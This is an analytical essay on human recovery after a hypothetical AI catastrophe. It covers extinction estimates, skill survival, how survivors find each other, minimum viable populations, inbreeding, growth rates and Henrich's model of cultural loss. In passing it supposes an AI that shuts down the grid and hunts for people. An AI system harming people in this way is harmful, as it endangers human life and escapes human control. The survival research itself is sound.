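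Rodriguez considerably exaggerated the problem of finding seed when she told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of farmed crops do not produce viable seeds and that survivors would therefore need to find traditional varieties. Even hybrid maize grows from saved seed, and most European wheat, barley and beans grow well from it. Someone who found a barn full of wheat could probably sow some of it, provided nobody had dried it at too high a temperature.

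A beginner's first harvest might still fail because of slugs, late sowing or poor soil. A person with ten years of tinned food could try again, having learned something from the failure. But after a shutdown, people would have eaten their reserves by the time the crop failed, and perhaps the seed as well.

### Would collapse lead directly to extinction?

Rodriguez estimated how likely each of three catastrophes was to cause extinction within about a generation, assuming civilisation collapsed. She gave her estimates in words such as "very unlikely", and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the percentages she attached to them.

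| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people killed at first | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Destroyed infrastructure, severe cooling | Destroyed infrastructure, temporary cooling |
| Survivors after the hardest years | 10–100 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
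| Chance of extinction | Below 0.01% | 1–10% | 10–30% |

In Case 1, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, hunger and fighting would kill most of the initial survivors, but at least tens of millions would be left, many of them already subsistence farmers. In Case 2, she assumes the war destroys 55% of the stores and cold weather ruins farming across most of the Northern Hemisphere for up to ten years. People could still farm in parts of the Southern Hemisphere and fish elsewhere.

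In Case 3, food would be plentiful. Even the scarcest supplies would theoretically last 800,000 people at least 50 years, although much would spoil sooner. Droughts, disease and storms would be the danger, because they would strike small groups that might never find one another. If there were 80 groups of 10,000 people and each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be about 1 in 5,000. With eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, it would be about 17%. Both estimates treat the groups' fates as independent, as does her calculation for eight million survivors.

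The most detailed objection is that Rodriguez is far too pessimistic about Case 1. A commenter pointed out that half as many people would need half as much food, and that they could keep the better half of the farmland, oil wells and power stations running. Farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy, so there would be plenty of workers to spare. Food production per person did not collapse after the Black Death.

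Another commenter replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, and that soldiers probably could not replace them. If people then stopped cooperating in groups larger than about a hundred, they might have to hunt and forage, and so many hunters could wipe out the game. The optimistic argument seems stronger for an ordinary pandemic. It would not help much after an AI catastrophe that also shut down the grid, because survivors could no longer keep the best half of everything running.

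Rodriguez's calculations are also inconsistent. For Case 1, she divides the four billion initial survivors into groups and calculates the chance that every group dies. A commenter noticed that she also expects conflict to reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million, so she should have started from that smaller number. Correcting this would probably change little, since her calculations for only 800,000 people give a low chance of extinction for most group sizes.

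Readers criticized the estimates for Case 2 from both sides. Eight hundred million is about the world's population in 1750, and one reader thought that modern crops and knowledge should bring the risk below 1%, even with the cold. Another was less confident because survivors might regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons before anyone restored law and order.

The 75,000 urban survivors in Europe have suffered the same losses as people in Case 3, but without the cooling or ruined infrastructure, so their prospects should be better. Rodriguez gives no estimate for this combination. Grilo puts the worldwide chance of extinction at about 0.17%, but only by assuming that the chance is a hundredth of what it would be with the cooling and ruined infrastructure. Rodriguez thinks that, even without such damage, extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors worldwide falls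 to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. If Europe's 75,000 were the only people left on Earth, they would be near the top of that range.

### Which skills would survive by chance

Suppose 10,000 Europeans have a certain skill and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of living. On average, one of them survives. The chance that a particular person dies is 0.9999, so the chance that all of them die is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives:

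1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The chance that two or more experts survive is only about 26%, so a surviving expert would often have no colleague to consult.

| Europeans with the skill | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically certain |

Skills such as nursing, plumbing, car repair and farming would therefore survive at almost any plausible number of survivors. Rodriguez argued on the podcast that the rarest knowledge is usually the least valuable to survivors. Brain surgeons, for example, are far rarer than general practitioners, and a village could manage much better without a brain surgeon. She also found that many chemists with doctorates would survive the loss of 99% of humanity, and that essential skills would start to disappear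 only at around 99.99%.

This is reassuring about medicine but less so about industry, where one missing specialist can hold up everyone else. If a job needs five kinds of specialist and there were 10,000 of each, the chance that at least one of each survives is 0.63^5, or about 10%. Rodriguez acknowledges that nobody knows how to run a whole power grid alone. She found no irreplaceable job, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because the power companies she tried to ask about their hardest-to-replace staff declined to talk to her.

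Books would fill some of the gaps. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. She also searched a bestselling survival handbook for the knowledge that might have saved several lost expeditions, and found almost all of it or a close substitute. But looking up a technique at a desk is much easier than getting it to work outdoors when hungry. Rodriguez accepts that much of medicine and science would be hard to learn from books alone, which makes the few surviving practitioners more important.

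### How survivors could find each other

Surviving experts are of little use to people who cannot find them. Suppose someone walks 20 kilometres a day and notices anyone within a kilometre of their route. They would search 40 square kilometres a day and need nearly 700 years to cover Europe. A thousand people could do it in about eight months if they never searched the same place twice, but they would first have to find one another. They also could not know whether any expert they were looking for was alive.

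Finding any survivor is much easier than finding a particular one. The same walker would come across another survivor every three or four days on average, if people were spread evenly and did not hide. Rodriguez, who spent only about an hour on the question, made a similar calculation for 800,000 survivors worldwide. She estimated that bands of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another band, and groups of a hundred an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She assumed that everyone was looking and that no seas or mountains were in the way.

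Real survivors would be more likely to find each other than people walking at random, because they would tend to use the same places. They would follow roads and railways, live near rivers and go into cities for supplies. A dated message painted on a motorway bridge could reach someone who passed a month later. Even without a message, many people would think to try the cathedral or main railway station of the nearest large city. Rodriguez suggests lighting fires on high ground, which people could see from much further away than an occupied house.

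Cars would let people search much faster, but perhaps not for long. Rodriguez thinks petrol would remain usable for about five years and diesel for ten, while a commenter says petrol would last only three to six months. Petrol would probably keep longer in sealed underground tanks than in a can in a garage, but survivors would be wise to make their long journeys in the first year.

Radio could bring people together fastest. Rodriguez describes prisoners of war who built receivers from wire, pencil graphite and rusty razor blades. Somebody would also have to transmit. If Europe had 300,000 licensed radio amateurs, about 30 would survive, and one with a solar panel and a short-wave set could reach listeners across much of the continent. A message might give a meeting place and ask for a doctor or an electrician. Transmitting would be safe only if the AI had stopped looking for people.

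Gathering would help the survivors more than any single skill. If all 75,000 gathered in 100 towns, each town would have about 750 people, including roughly 14 farmers and three doctors. If the residents of each town listed their skills, messengers could look for a rare expert by visiting 100 towns instead of searching ten million square kilometres.

Fear of disease might keep people apart for some time. Rodriguez considers this one of her main uncertainties, but thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would avoid each other for a whole generation, since larger groups could divide up the work. But even after ten years apart, many of the older experts would be dead and most of the stored fuel would be useless.

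### If deaths cluster by place or trade

The 63% figure depends on each person's chance of survival being independent. Suppose instead that a disease kills everyone in most places and misses one place in 10,000 entirely. If the 10,000 people with a skill all work at 100 sites of 100 people each, the chance that at least one site escapes is only about 1%. The average number of surviving experts is still one, because if a site did escape, about a hundred experts would survive together, probably with their tools.

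Clustering by trade also changes the average number of survivors with a given skill. Hospital staff might be exposed to a new disease early and often. If their chance of survival were a tenth of everyone else's, a speciality with 10,000 members would have about a 10% chance of leaving a survivor, instead of 63%. People who work alone or far from towns might have ten times the usual chance. If 10,000 of them shared a skill, ten would survive on average, and the skill would almost certainly not be lost. A shutdown would similarly favour farmers over office workers, so the survivors would know more about growing food than a random sample of Europeans.

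Survivors might also cluster by family if inherited immunity saved them. More of the small children would then have a living parent or older sibling, and fewer people would spend the first winter alone.

Of the ways survivors could be clustered, a single untouched city of 75,000 people would best meet their immediate needs. If its residents were typical of Europe, it would have perhaps 300 doctors and about 1,400 farmers, though a real city would have fewer farmers. Nobody would need to search for them. But almost everyone who knew how to run a particular chip factory or make a particular drug would be dead unless they happened to live there. Scattered survivors might include a few more of these specialists, but they could easily never meet anyone able to use what they knew.

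## How many people a population needs to avoid dying out

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a specified chance of surviving for a specified time. Published estimates for humans range from 98 to 44,000 people. Most of the studies are about spaceships, and one is about the first settlers of Australia, so their assumptions need checking before applying the figures to survivors on Earth.

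The 5,000 farmers in the valley exceed nearly all of these minimums, while the 150 people in the shelter exceed only the lowest. Europe's 75,000 urban survivors would exceed them all if they came together, but a person living alone in a suburb would not meet any of them.

### Bad luck in a small group

A small group can die out by chance even if everyone in it is healthy and well fed. If ten survivors have three children between them, there is a one-in-four chance that all three are the same sex. With 30 children, the chance is about one in 500 million. Death rates also vary less by chance in larger groups. A group of ten might lose three adults in one winter, while a valley of 5,000 can expect roughly the same share of its people to die each year.

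*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) simulated how groups of different sizes would fare in the century after first contact with outsiders. The simulation used birth and death rates from small-scale societies and added the extra deaths that contact had caused in Brazil. Groups of two died out 98% of the time, and groups of more than 500 almost never did. Changes in birth and death rates made the most difference to groups of about 15, while luck mattered most in the very smallest groups.

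An urban survivor who gathered everyone within 20 kilometres would have a group of about ten people. Whether a group of roughly that size lasted might depend on having one good midwife.

Small populations may also need more births per woman than large ones. Demographers usually say that 2.1 children per woman will keep a population steady. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure ignores random differences in family size, which could lead a small population to extinction even at 2.1.

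A second disaster, such as a fire, flood or epidemic, could kill everyone in a single settlement. Spreading people over several settlements greatly reduces the risk of losing everyone, provided that disasters strike each settlement independently, as Rodriguez's calculations assume. The 5,000 farmers could safely split into ten villages. The 150 people from the shelter would probably do better to stay together at first, because ten settlements of 15 people would each be very vulnerable to ordinary bad luck.

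### Inbreeding and effective population size

Most people carry a few gene variants that are harmful only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. Related parents are more likely to carry the same variants, so their children are less healthy and less fertile on average, an effect called inbreeding depression.

Geneticists measure inbreeding as the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. This is 25% for the child of a brother and sister, 6.25% for the child of first cousins and about 1.6% for the child of second cousins. The harm rises gradually with inbreeding. Among children of first cousins, perhaps three or four more in every hundred die before adulthood than among other children. A population could survive these extra deaths if it had plenty of births.

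How fast a population becomes inbred depends on its effective population size, Ne. An idealised population of Ne people, each equally likely to become a parent, would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real population. Ne is usually smaller than the headcount because some people have no children and others have many. An uneven sex ratio also lowers it. With M men and F women who can have children, Ne is 4MF/(M + F), so a submarine with 150 men and five women would have an effective size of about 19.

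The formula for the loss of variation is:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

H is the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from the population differ, and t is the number of generations. The table applies the formula to the 150 people in the shelter, assuming the population never grows. Ten generations would take about 280 years.

| Effective size of the 150 | Variation left after ten generations | Average inbreeding by then |
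|---|---|---|
| 150 (everyone counts fully) | 97% | 3% |
| 50 (a third of the headcount) | 90% | 10% |
| 15 (a tenth of the headcount) | 71% | 29% |

At an effective size of 15, the average person would end up more inbred than the child of a brother and sister. The one-tenth ratio is an average for wildlife. Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019) apply it to people in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, but warn that the true ratio varies a great deal. One-tenth seems low for a settled human group in which most adults have children. Slow inbreeding also does less damage than the same amount of inbreeding all at once, because natural selection has time to remove some of the most harmful gene variants.

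Population growth nearly stops the loss of genetic variation. If the shelter group starts with an effective size of 50 and grows by 1% a year, it will lose only about 4% of its variation, however long it lasts, because most of the loss happens in the first few generations, while numbers are low. The danger to a group of 150 is therefore that it might stay that small, perhaps because its members cannot leave a small island or clear enough land.

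### Why the published minimums differ

Conservation biologists have used the 50/500 rule since 1980. An effective size of 50 limits the rise in inbreeding to 1% per generation, a rate thought tolerable in the short term, and an effective size of 500 preserves enough genetic variation for a species to keep adapting. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the lower figure may need doubling. If effective size is one-tenth of the headcount, the rule's two thresholds correspond to 500 and 5,000 people. The rule covers only genetics, so a population large enough to meet it could still starve.

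Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a planet orbiting the nearest star. Their program followed each crew member through birth, mating, accident and death, and did not allow relatives to mate. A crew of 50 succeeded about half the time, crews of 68 or more succeeded at least 94% of the time, and a crew of 98 succeeded in every run.

These crews lived under strict rules. Couples could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and births stopped whenever the ship was 90% full. Marin and Beluffi left out mutation and the random loss of gene variants, and they call 98 a lower limit. They included a disaster that killed 30% of the crew in year 2500, but by then every surviving crew had grown to several hundred people and could easily absorb the loss. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would be more likely to face another disaster early,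 while their numbers were still low.

The simulation is more useful for showing that a large founding population delays extinction but does not prevent it if women have too few children. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the average at two children per woman and allowed births only between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

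The anthropologist John Moore had earlier proposed 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulation. Marin and Beluffi got a lower number partly because they allowed more years for childbearing and let people have children with more than one partner.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, reached a similar figure, 110, without considering genetics. He compared the work that settlers on Mars would need to do with the time available for it. Each person has to do less as the group grows, because many people can share one air system or one ironworks. After allowing for sleep, meals, children and the elderly, he estimated that a group could spend 31.25% of its time working. The necessary work falls below that level once the group reaches 110 people.

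Survivors on Earth might need fewer people for a simple life than Salotti's settlers, because they would not have to manufacture air. But the settlers arrive with modern tools and a plan, and Salotti admits that his estimate is rough. It is close to Marin and Beluffi's only by coincidence, since they were measuring different things.

The highest figures come from the anthropologist Cameron Smith. His *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) gives a range of 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only about 150 years, or five generations. He wanted the colonists to arrive numerous and genetically diverse even after a catastrophe on the way. A draft abstract, posted as *Interstellar Migration Ship Population* (2013), gives 18,000 to 60,000, "depending on the safety factor employed". In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, Smith asked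 whether the travellers would want to "just squeak by" or to go in good health. A ship's designer can plan for good health, but survivors of a catastrophe do not choose their numbers, and squeaking by would be enough for them to avoid dying out.

Bradshaw and colleagues make assumptions that fit survivors better. They modelled the first people to reach Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania when sea levels were lower. In their model, nobody manages births and disasters keep happening. A founding group of 1,300 to 1,550 people had about a 10% chance of falling below 50 within 100 generations, or roughly 2,800 years. Bradshaw and colleagues counted a fall below 50 as extinction because they thought such a small group could not avoid inbreeding depression.

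They need so many people largely because their population grows slowly. It grows by 0.37% a year in normal times, so it takes about 187 years to double, and a disaster kills half of it once every 198 years on average. Growth and disasters almost cancel out, so the population drifts up and down for centuries with little tendency to grow. At 2% growth, the same population would recover from each disaster in about 35 years, and a much smaller founding group should be safe. Bradshaw and colleagues found that survival and birth rates strongly affected the risk of dying out, while the number of people the land could feed hardly mattered.

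In the model, ten groups of 130 to 155 founders, arriving about 70 years apart, faced roughly the same risk of dying out as one large group. The people from the shelter could be one such group. If they met others of similar size every couple of generations, their population would be much more likely to survive than 150 people alone.

| Estimate | Minimum | Period | Main danger considered | Important omission |
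|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/500 rule | Effective size of 50 or 500 | Short or long term | Inbreeding, loss of variation | Disasters |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Failure to find an unrelated partner | Early disasters |
| Salotti | 110 | Not fixed | Too little labour | Genetics |
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | Too few partners | Later adjustment of births |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 | About 2,800 years | Repeated disasters | Rapid growth |
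| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | About 150 years | Loss of variation, a major disaster | Repeated simulation |

On Earth, a few hundred survivors of suitable ages, with room to expand, would have a reasonable chance of avoiding extinction. If growth was slow, a population of over a thousand would be much safer. Smith's figure of tens of thousands would be better still, but his argument doesn't imply that a smaller population must die out.

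### Real founding groups

Some real populations have started with fewer people than any of these minimums. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, a small island in the Pacific, with six Polynesian men, eleven women and a baby girl. Within about ten years, all but one of the 15 men were dead, most by violence. The women and children survived, and the population grew by about 3% a year to reach 193 by 1856. The islanders had to move to Norfolk Island because they were running out of land.

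Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has had permanent settlers since 1816. Its few hundred people descend largely from about 15 founders, who arrived over many decades. Asthma is unusually common there, probably because some of the founders had it. The population has lasted two centuries despite this inherited asthma, though with help from passing ships and, later, modern medicine.

Both islands are famous partly because their settlements lasted. Castaways who died out left no descendants to study, so these cases show that a tiny group can last, but not how often. Pitcairn also received a few newcomers in the 1820s.

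The first Māori settlers are a better guide to what a few hundred people could do. *Human Evolution in Polynesia* (Whyte, Marshall and Chambers, 2005) compared the DNA of living Māori and other Polynesians and estimated that about 190 women (range 170 to 230) founded the population of New Zealand. According to the Royal Society of New Zealand's *Mitochondria and Maori migrations*, an earlier study estimated 50 to 100 women, which would fit eight to ten canoes carrying five to ten women each.

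If as many men came as women, the Māori population began with about 380 founders. *The Founding Mothers* (2008), a blog post, gives a rough figure of 100,000 Māori by the late eighteenth century, some 480 years after settlement. To reach that number, the population would have had to grow by nearly 1.2% a year. Bradshaw and colleagues think the genetic estimate could correspond to as many as 4,600 actual people. Growth of about 0.6% a year would then have been enough.

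The skeletal evidence does not fit either account well. In *Modeling the prehistoric Maori population*, Slade, Molloy and Sutton combined ages at death from skeletons with estimates of fertility and got a growth rate too low to have populated New Zealand in the time available. Since people did populate it, the skeletons may be a misleading guide to how long most people lived.

### Crash and rebound in the Amazon

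Hamilton and colleagues also studied Indigenous populations in Brazil after contact with outsiders brought disease and violence. Three in four of the groups with a recorded collapse lost more than 80% of their people. Most of the surviving groups were growing again within ten years, many by 3% to 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth ever recorded in humans.

In the 128 groups with suitable records, the median lowest population was 108 people. Three groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the minimum viable population in the region is on the order of 100 people.

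That conclusion overstates the odds of survival. The sample leaves out the low points of the roughly 75% of Brazil's known Indigenous societies that had already died out. The median low point of 108 means only that half of the surviving groups had fallen below 108 people at some stage. Some of the growth also came from immigration and from groups joining together, which would require living neighbours. The simulation in which groups of more than 500 almost never died out covered just 100 years and left out inbreeding.

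The rebound is still encouraging. Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that groups nearer to towns and roads recovered faster, though they caution that the effect of medical care may be hard to detect. If an AI catastrophe passed quickly and left the land intact, a few hundred people might double their numbers in a generation.

### A disputed bottleneck

Geneticists disagree about whether humanity's ancestors once came close to extinction. Hu and colleagues reported in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for about 117,000 years. Their program, FitCoal, estimates past population sizes from how common different gene variants are in people today.

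Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested FitCoal on simulated data from a population that had declined only mildly. The program wrongly found a severe bottleneck, while two other methods did not. Deng and colleagues also objected that Hu and colleagues had detected the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, though it should appear in both because everyone alive today shares ancestors from that period. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better.

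The original team has since defended its result. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues ran ten billion simulations and found FitCoal much more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to build their test. When the simulated population had gone through a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. The team also found no significant difference between African and other populations, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026).

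This answers part of the criticism. But the main complaint was that the method might detect bottlenecks that never happened, and it could do that even if it also detects real ones. The question remains open, and an argument about survival should not depend on the answer.

Even if the bottleneck happened, it would be weak evidence that a small population can survive. The 1,280 were only the breeding individuals, so the whole population would have been larger, perhaps 13,000 at the one-tenth ratio, and they already knew how to live where they were. The bottleneck would show that a population of thousands can last a very long time without growing. That is somewhat encouraging for the 5,000 in the valley, but much less so for the 150 in the shelter.

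### Growing to a million

A population reaches one million in ln(1,000,000/N) ÷ ln(1 + r) years, where N is the starting population and r is the yearly growth rate. At 1% growth, the valley would take 5.30 ÷ 0.00995, or about 530 years.

| Yearly growth | Comparable case | A: 5,000 in the valley | B: 150 in the shelter | C: 75,000 urban survivors, if united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37% | The model of early Australia, between disasters | 1,430 years | 2,380 years | 700 years |
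| 1% | Roughly the Māori, from about 380 founders | 530 years | 880 years | 260 years |
| 2% | None of the cases above | 270 years | 440 years | 130 years |
| 3% | Pitcairn, 1790–1856 | 180 years | 300 years | 90 years |

The shelter starts with about one-thirtieth as many people as the valley but takes less than twice as long. A low growth rate adds more time than a small starting population does.

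To grow by 1% a year, a population needs ten more births than deaths for every thousand people, such as 40 births and 30 deaths. In the valley, that would mean 200 births and 150 deaths in the first year, and in the shelter, six births and four or five deaths. To grow by 2%, a population with those rates would have to cut deaths to 20 per thousand or raise births to 50.

The number of children each woman needs to have depends on how many of them survive. With 28 years between generations, 1% growth a year requires about 1.3 daughters per woman who live to have children, and 2% requires about 1.7. If only half of all girls live that long, women must have an average of 5.3 children for 1% growth and 6.9 for 2%. If nine in ten do, 2.9 and 3.8 are enough. Hamilton and colleagues give an average of 5.8 births per woman across 81 small-scale societies. At that birth rate, a population could grow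 2% a year if about 60% of girls lived to have children. Clean water and safer births could therefore speed up growth as much as larger families.

Few populations keep up such rates for centuries. In the models in *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, people fill the continent in just under 5,000 years, reaching a population of up to 6.5 million. From 1,300 founders, that is average growth of about 0.17% a year, although growth would slow as the land filled up. Simulations in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* suggest that foragers' numbers often rise and fall in cycles as they deplete their food and it recovers. At 1% growth, each disaster that killed half the population would add 70 years to the times in the table.

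The urban survivors would also include few women of childbearing age. About one in six Europeans is a woman aged 15 to 44, so 75,000 randomly chosen survivors would include roughly 12,500, along with many people too old to have children. Deaths would probably exceed births for some years even if every young woman wanted a large family. If the survivors had 1.4 children per woman, as Europeans now do, and nearly all those children lived, there would be fewer than 2,000 people after ten generations. Surviving the catastrophe would not by itself make people want five children, though they would probably have more than 1.4 once contraceptives ran out.

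## How many people it takes to keep skills alive

A population can grow for centuries and still forget how to make things. The 5,000 farmers in the valley are enough to avoid dying out, but may be too few to keep up a difficult craft such as boatbuilding. The last boatbuilder might die before training anyone. Even if the valley always had a boatbuilder, each might learn the craft a little less well than the one before, until the boats were no longer worth building.

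### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled the gradual loss of skills in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, every learner tries to copy the best performer of the previous generation. Most end up worse because they misunderstand or forget something, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. A large group will probably include at least one learner who does better than the performer they copied, but a small group may not.

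The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The most common result falls short of the master's skill by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. For a curve of this shape, the average is 0.577β above the most common result. The best of N learners is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above it, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change from one generation to the next follows in three steps:

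1. The best performer in the old generation is β ln N above that generation's average.
2. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below that best performer.
3. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in average skill.

Change per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when the number of learners is:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

With fewer learners than N*, the average falls in every generation. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives the example of a grandmaster of archery who scores 150 and trains a class of novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. Here α is 120 and β is 20. The best of 1,000 pupils would score about 180 on average, so the next grandmaster would be better than the last. The best of ten would score only about 88. If that pupil taught another ten, the best would score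 about 25, and the class after that would hardly hit the target.

N includes only the learners in a population. Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 people included about 800 learners for any one craft, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. At the same ratio, the valley would have 1,000 learners, the shelter would have 30, and Europe's 75,000 urban survivors would include 15,000.

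| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | Population needed | Example populations large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 150 | A and C; B is on the borderline |
| 6 | 227 | 1,100 | A and C |
| 7 | 616 | 3,100 | A and C |
| 8 | 1,670 | 8,400 | C |
| 10 | 12,400 | 62,000 | C |

The urban survivors count as one population only if they can learn from one another. If they settled in 100 isolated towns of 750 people, each town would have 150 learners and could not maintain a skill with an α/β of 6. With regular contact between towns, perhaps through fairs or travelling apprentices, the same people could maintain a skill with an α/β of 10.

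The table is useful for comparing remedies, but it does not show how many people it takes to keep making hoes or radios, because nobody has measured α/β for most skills. Ten times as many learners would make up for an increase in α of only 2.3β, whereas teaching that reduced α by one β would cut the number of learners needed by almost two-thirds. A small group would therefore gain a lot from a good teacher.

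Henrich also considered a case in which a share p of learners copy the best performer and the rest copy their parents. Skill then rises or falls p times as fast, but N* stays the same. This version assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which seems optimistic.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Their ancestors walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

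Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Stone tools, however, became smaller and finer. This is consistent with the model, in which a population too small to keep up a hard skill can still improve at an easy one.

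The timing is harder to explain. With 800 learners who all copied the best performer, a skill with an α/β of 8 would decline by about 0.74β per generation. After nine generations, or roughly 250 years, the best performer would be no better than the average person had been at the start. But Tasmanians kept making bone tools for at least 6,000 years after the sea cut them off. The model can produce a decline this slow only if the skill was barely too hard for the population, or if very few learners copied anyone but their parents.

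In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that no learner could find the best performer on a whole island, and that the model requires unrealistically high values of α/β. Henrich replied that if people could learn only from the best performer nearby, the pool of learners would be smaller and losses more likely. He gave the archery class, where α/β is 6, as an example of a realistic value.

Read's own explanation was that people may sensibly give up a tool that is not worth the time it takes to practise. Henrich asked how anyone could know how much effort it takes to learn to throw a boomerang if nobody on the island threw one. He had also pointed out that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in a similar climate, used bows, nets and barbed spears.

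To separate climate from isolation, Henrich scored the toolkits of foraging peoples by counting the parts in their most complicated tools. Temperature alone predicted a score of about 27 for Tasmanians, but they scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 instead of about 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, an island with the same climate, kept in contact with the mainland and scored almost as high as expected. The Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt make a good comparison, but they are only two peoples, and Henrich introduced the scoring method in his reply to Read.

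Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If so, they did not lose their most difficult skills first, although the model predicts that they would. Vaesen and colleagues also describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them.

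*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues later that year, left Tasmania for a separate paper but did argue that bone tools were part of a larger set of skills. Henrich had suggested earlier that people used some of the tools to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians also seem to have lost. Sewing a fitted cloak is much harder than sharpening a bone, so this is a reasonable answer if the cloaks existed. Tasmania is still good evidence that a small, isolated population can go without useful tools for thousands of years, but it is poor evidence of why that happens.

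### Lost canoes and kayaks

Some island peoples have lost the ability to make boats, though they almost certainly still needed them. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders must have reached their Pacific islands in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for travel beyond the island group and useless for fishing. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands stopped making canoes for a time and then gradually relearned how, though their new canoes were cruder than the old ones. Henrich takes these cases from the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers and admits that the evidence is too thin to favour any particular model.

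The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost the kayak in the nineteenth century. By the usual account, an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to build one. The skill disappeared within a generation, rather than declining slowly as in Henrich's model. Inuit from Baffin Island later arrived and taught the Polar Inuit to make kayaks again. A community that lost a skill after an AI catastrophe might have no outsiders to teach it again.

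A small group could prevent this kind of loss with fairly little effort by teaching each important skill to several people of different ages. Preventing gradual decline is harder, because it can happen even when everyone is trained.

### Do larger populations have better tools?

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more elaborate tools. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which compares the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and their working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, for example, and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. They found that islands with small populations had simpler gear.

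Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population size accounted for between about a quarter and two-fifths of the differences in their toolkits, depending on the measure. But when Collard's team studied hunter-gatherers in North America, the risk of food running short predicted toolkits better than population size did, according to *Tool use as adaptation*. People who might starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised weapons, even if there are few of them. The result for farmers is more relevant to the valley.

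Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Only two supported an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues objected that three of the other six used the same or very similar data, and that another contained no test. They also criticised the studies for using census figures, when the theory concerns the number of people who learn from one another. A band of 200 people who often visit their neighbours may share skills with thousands.

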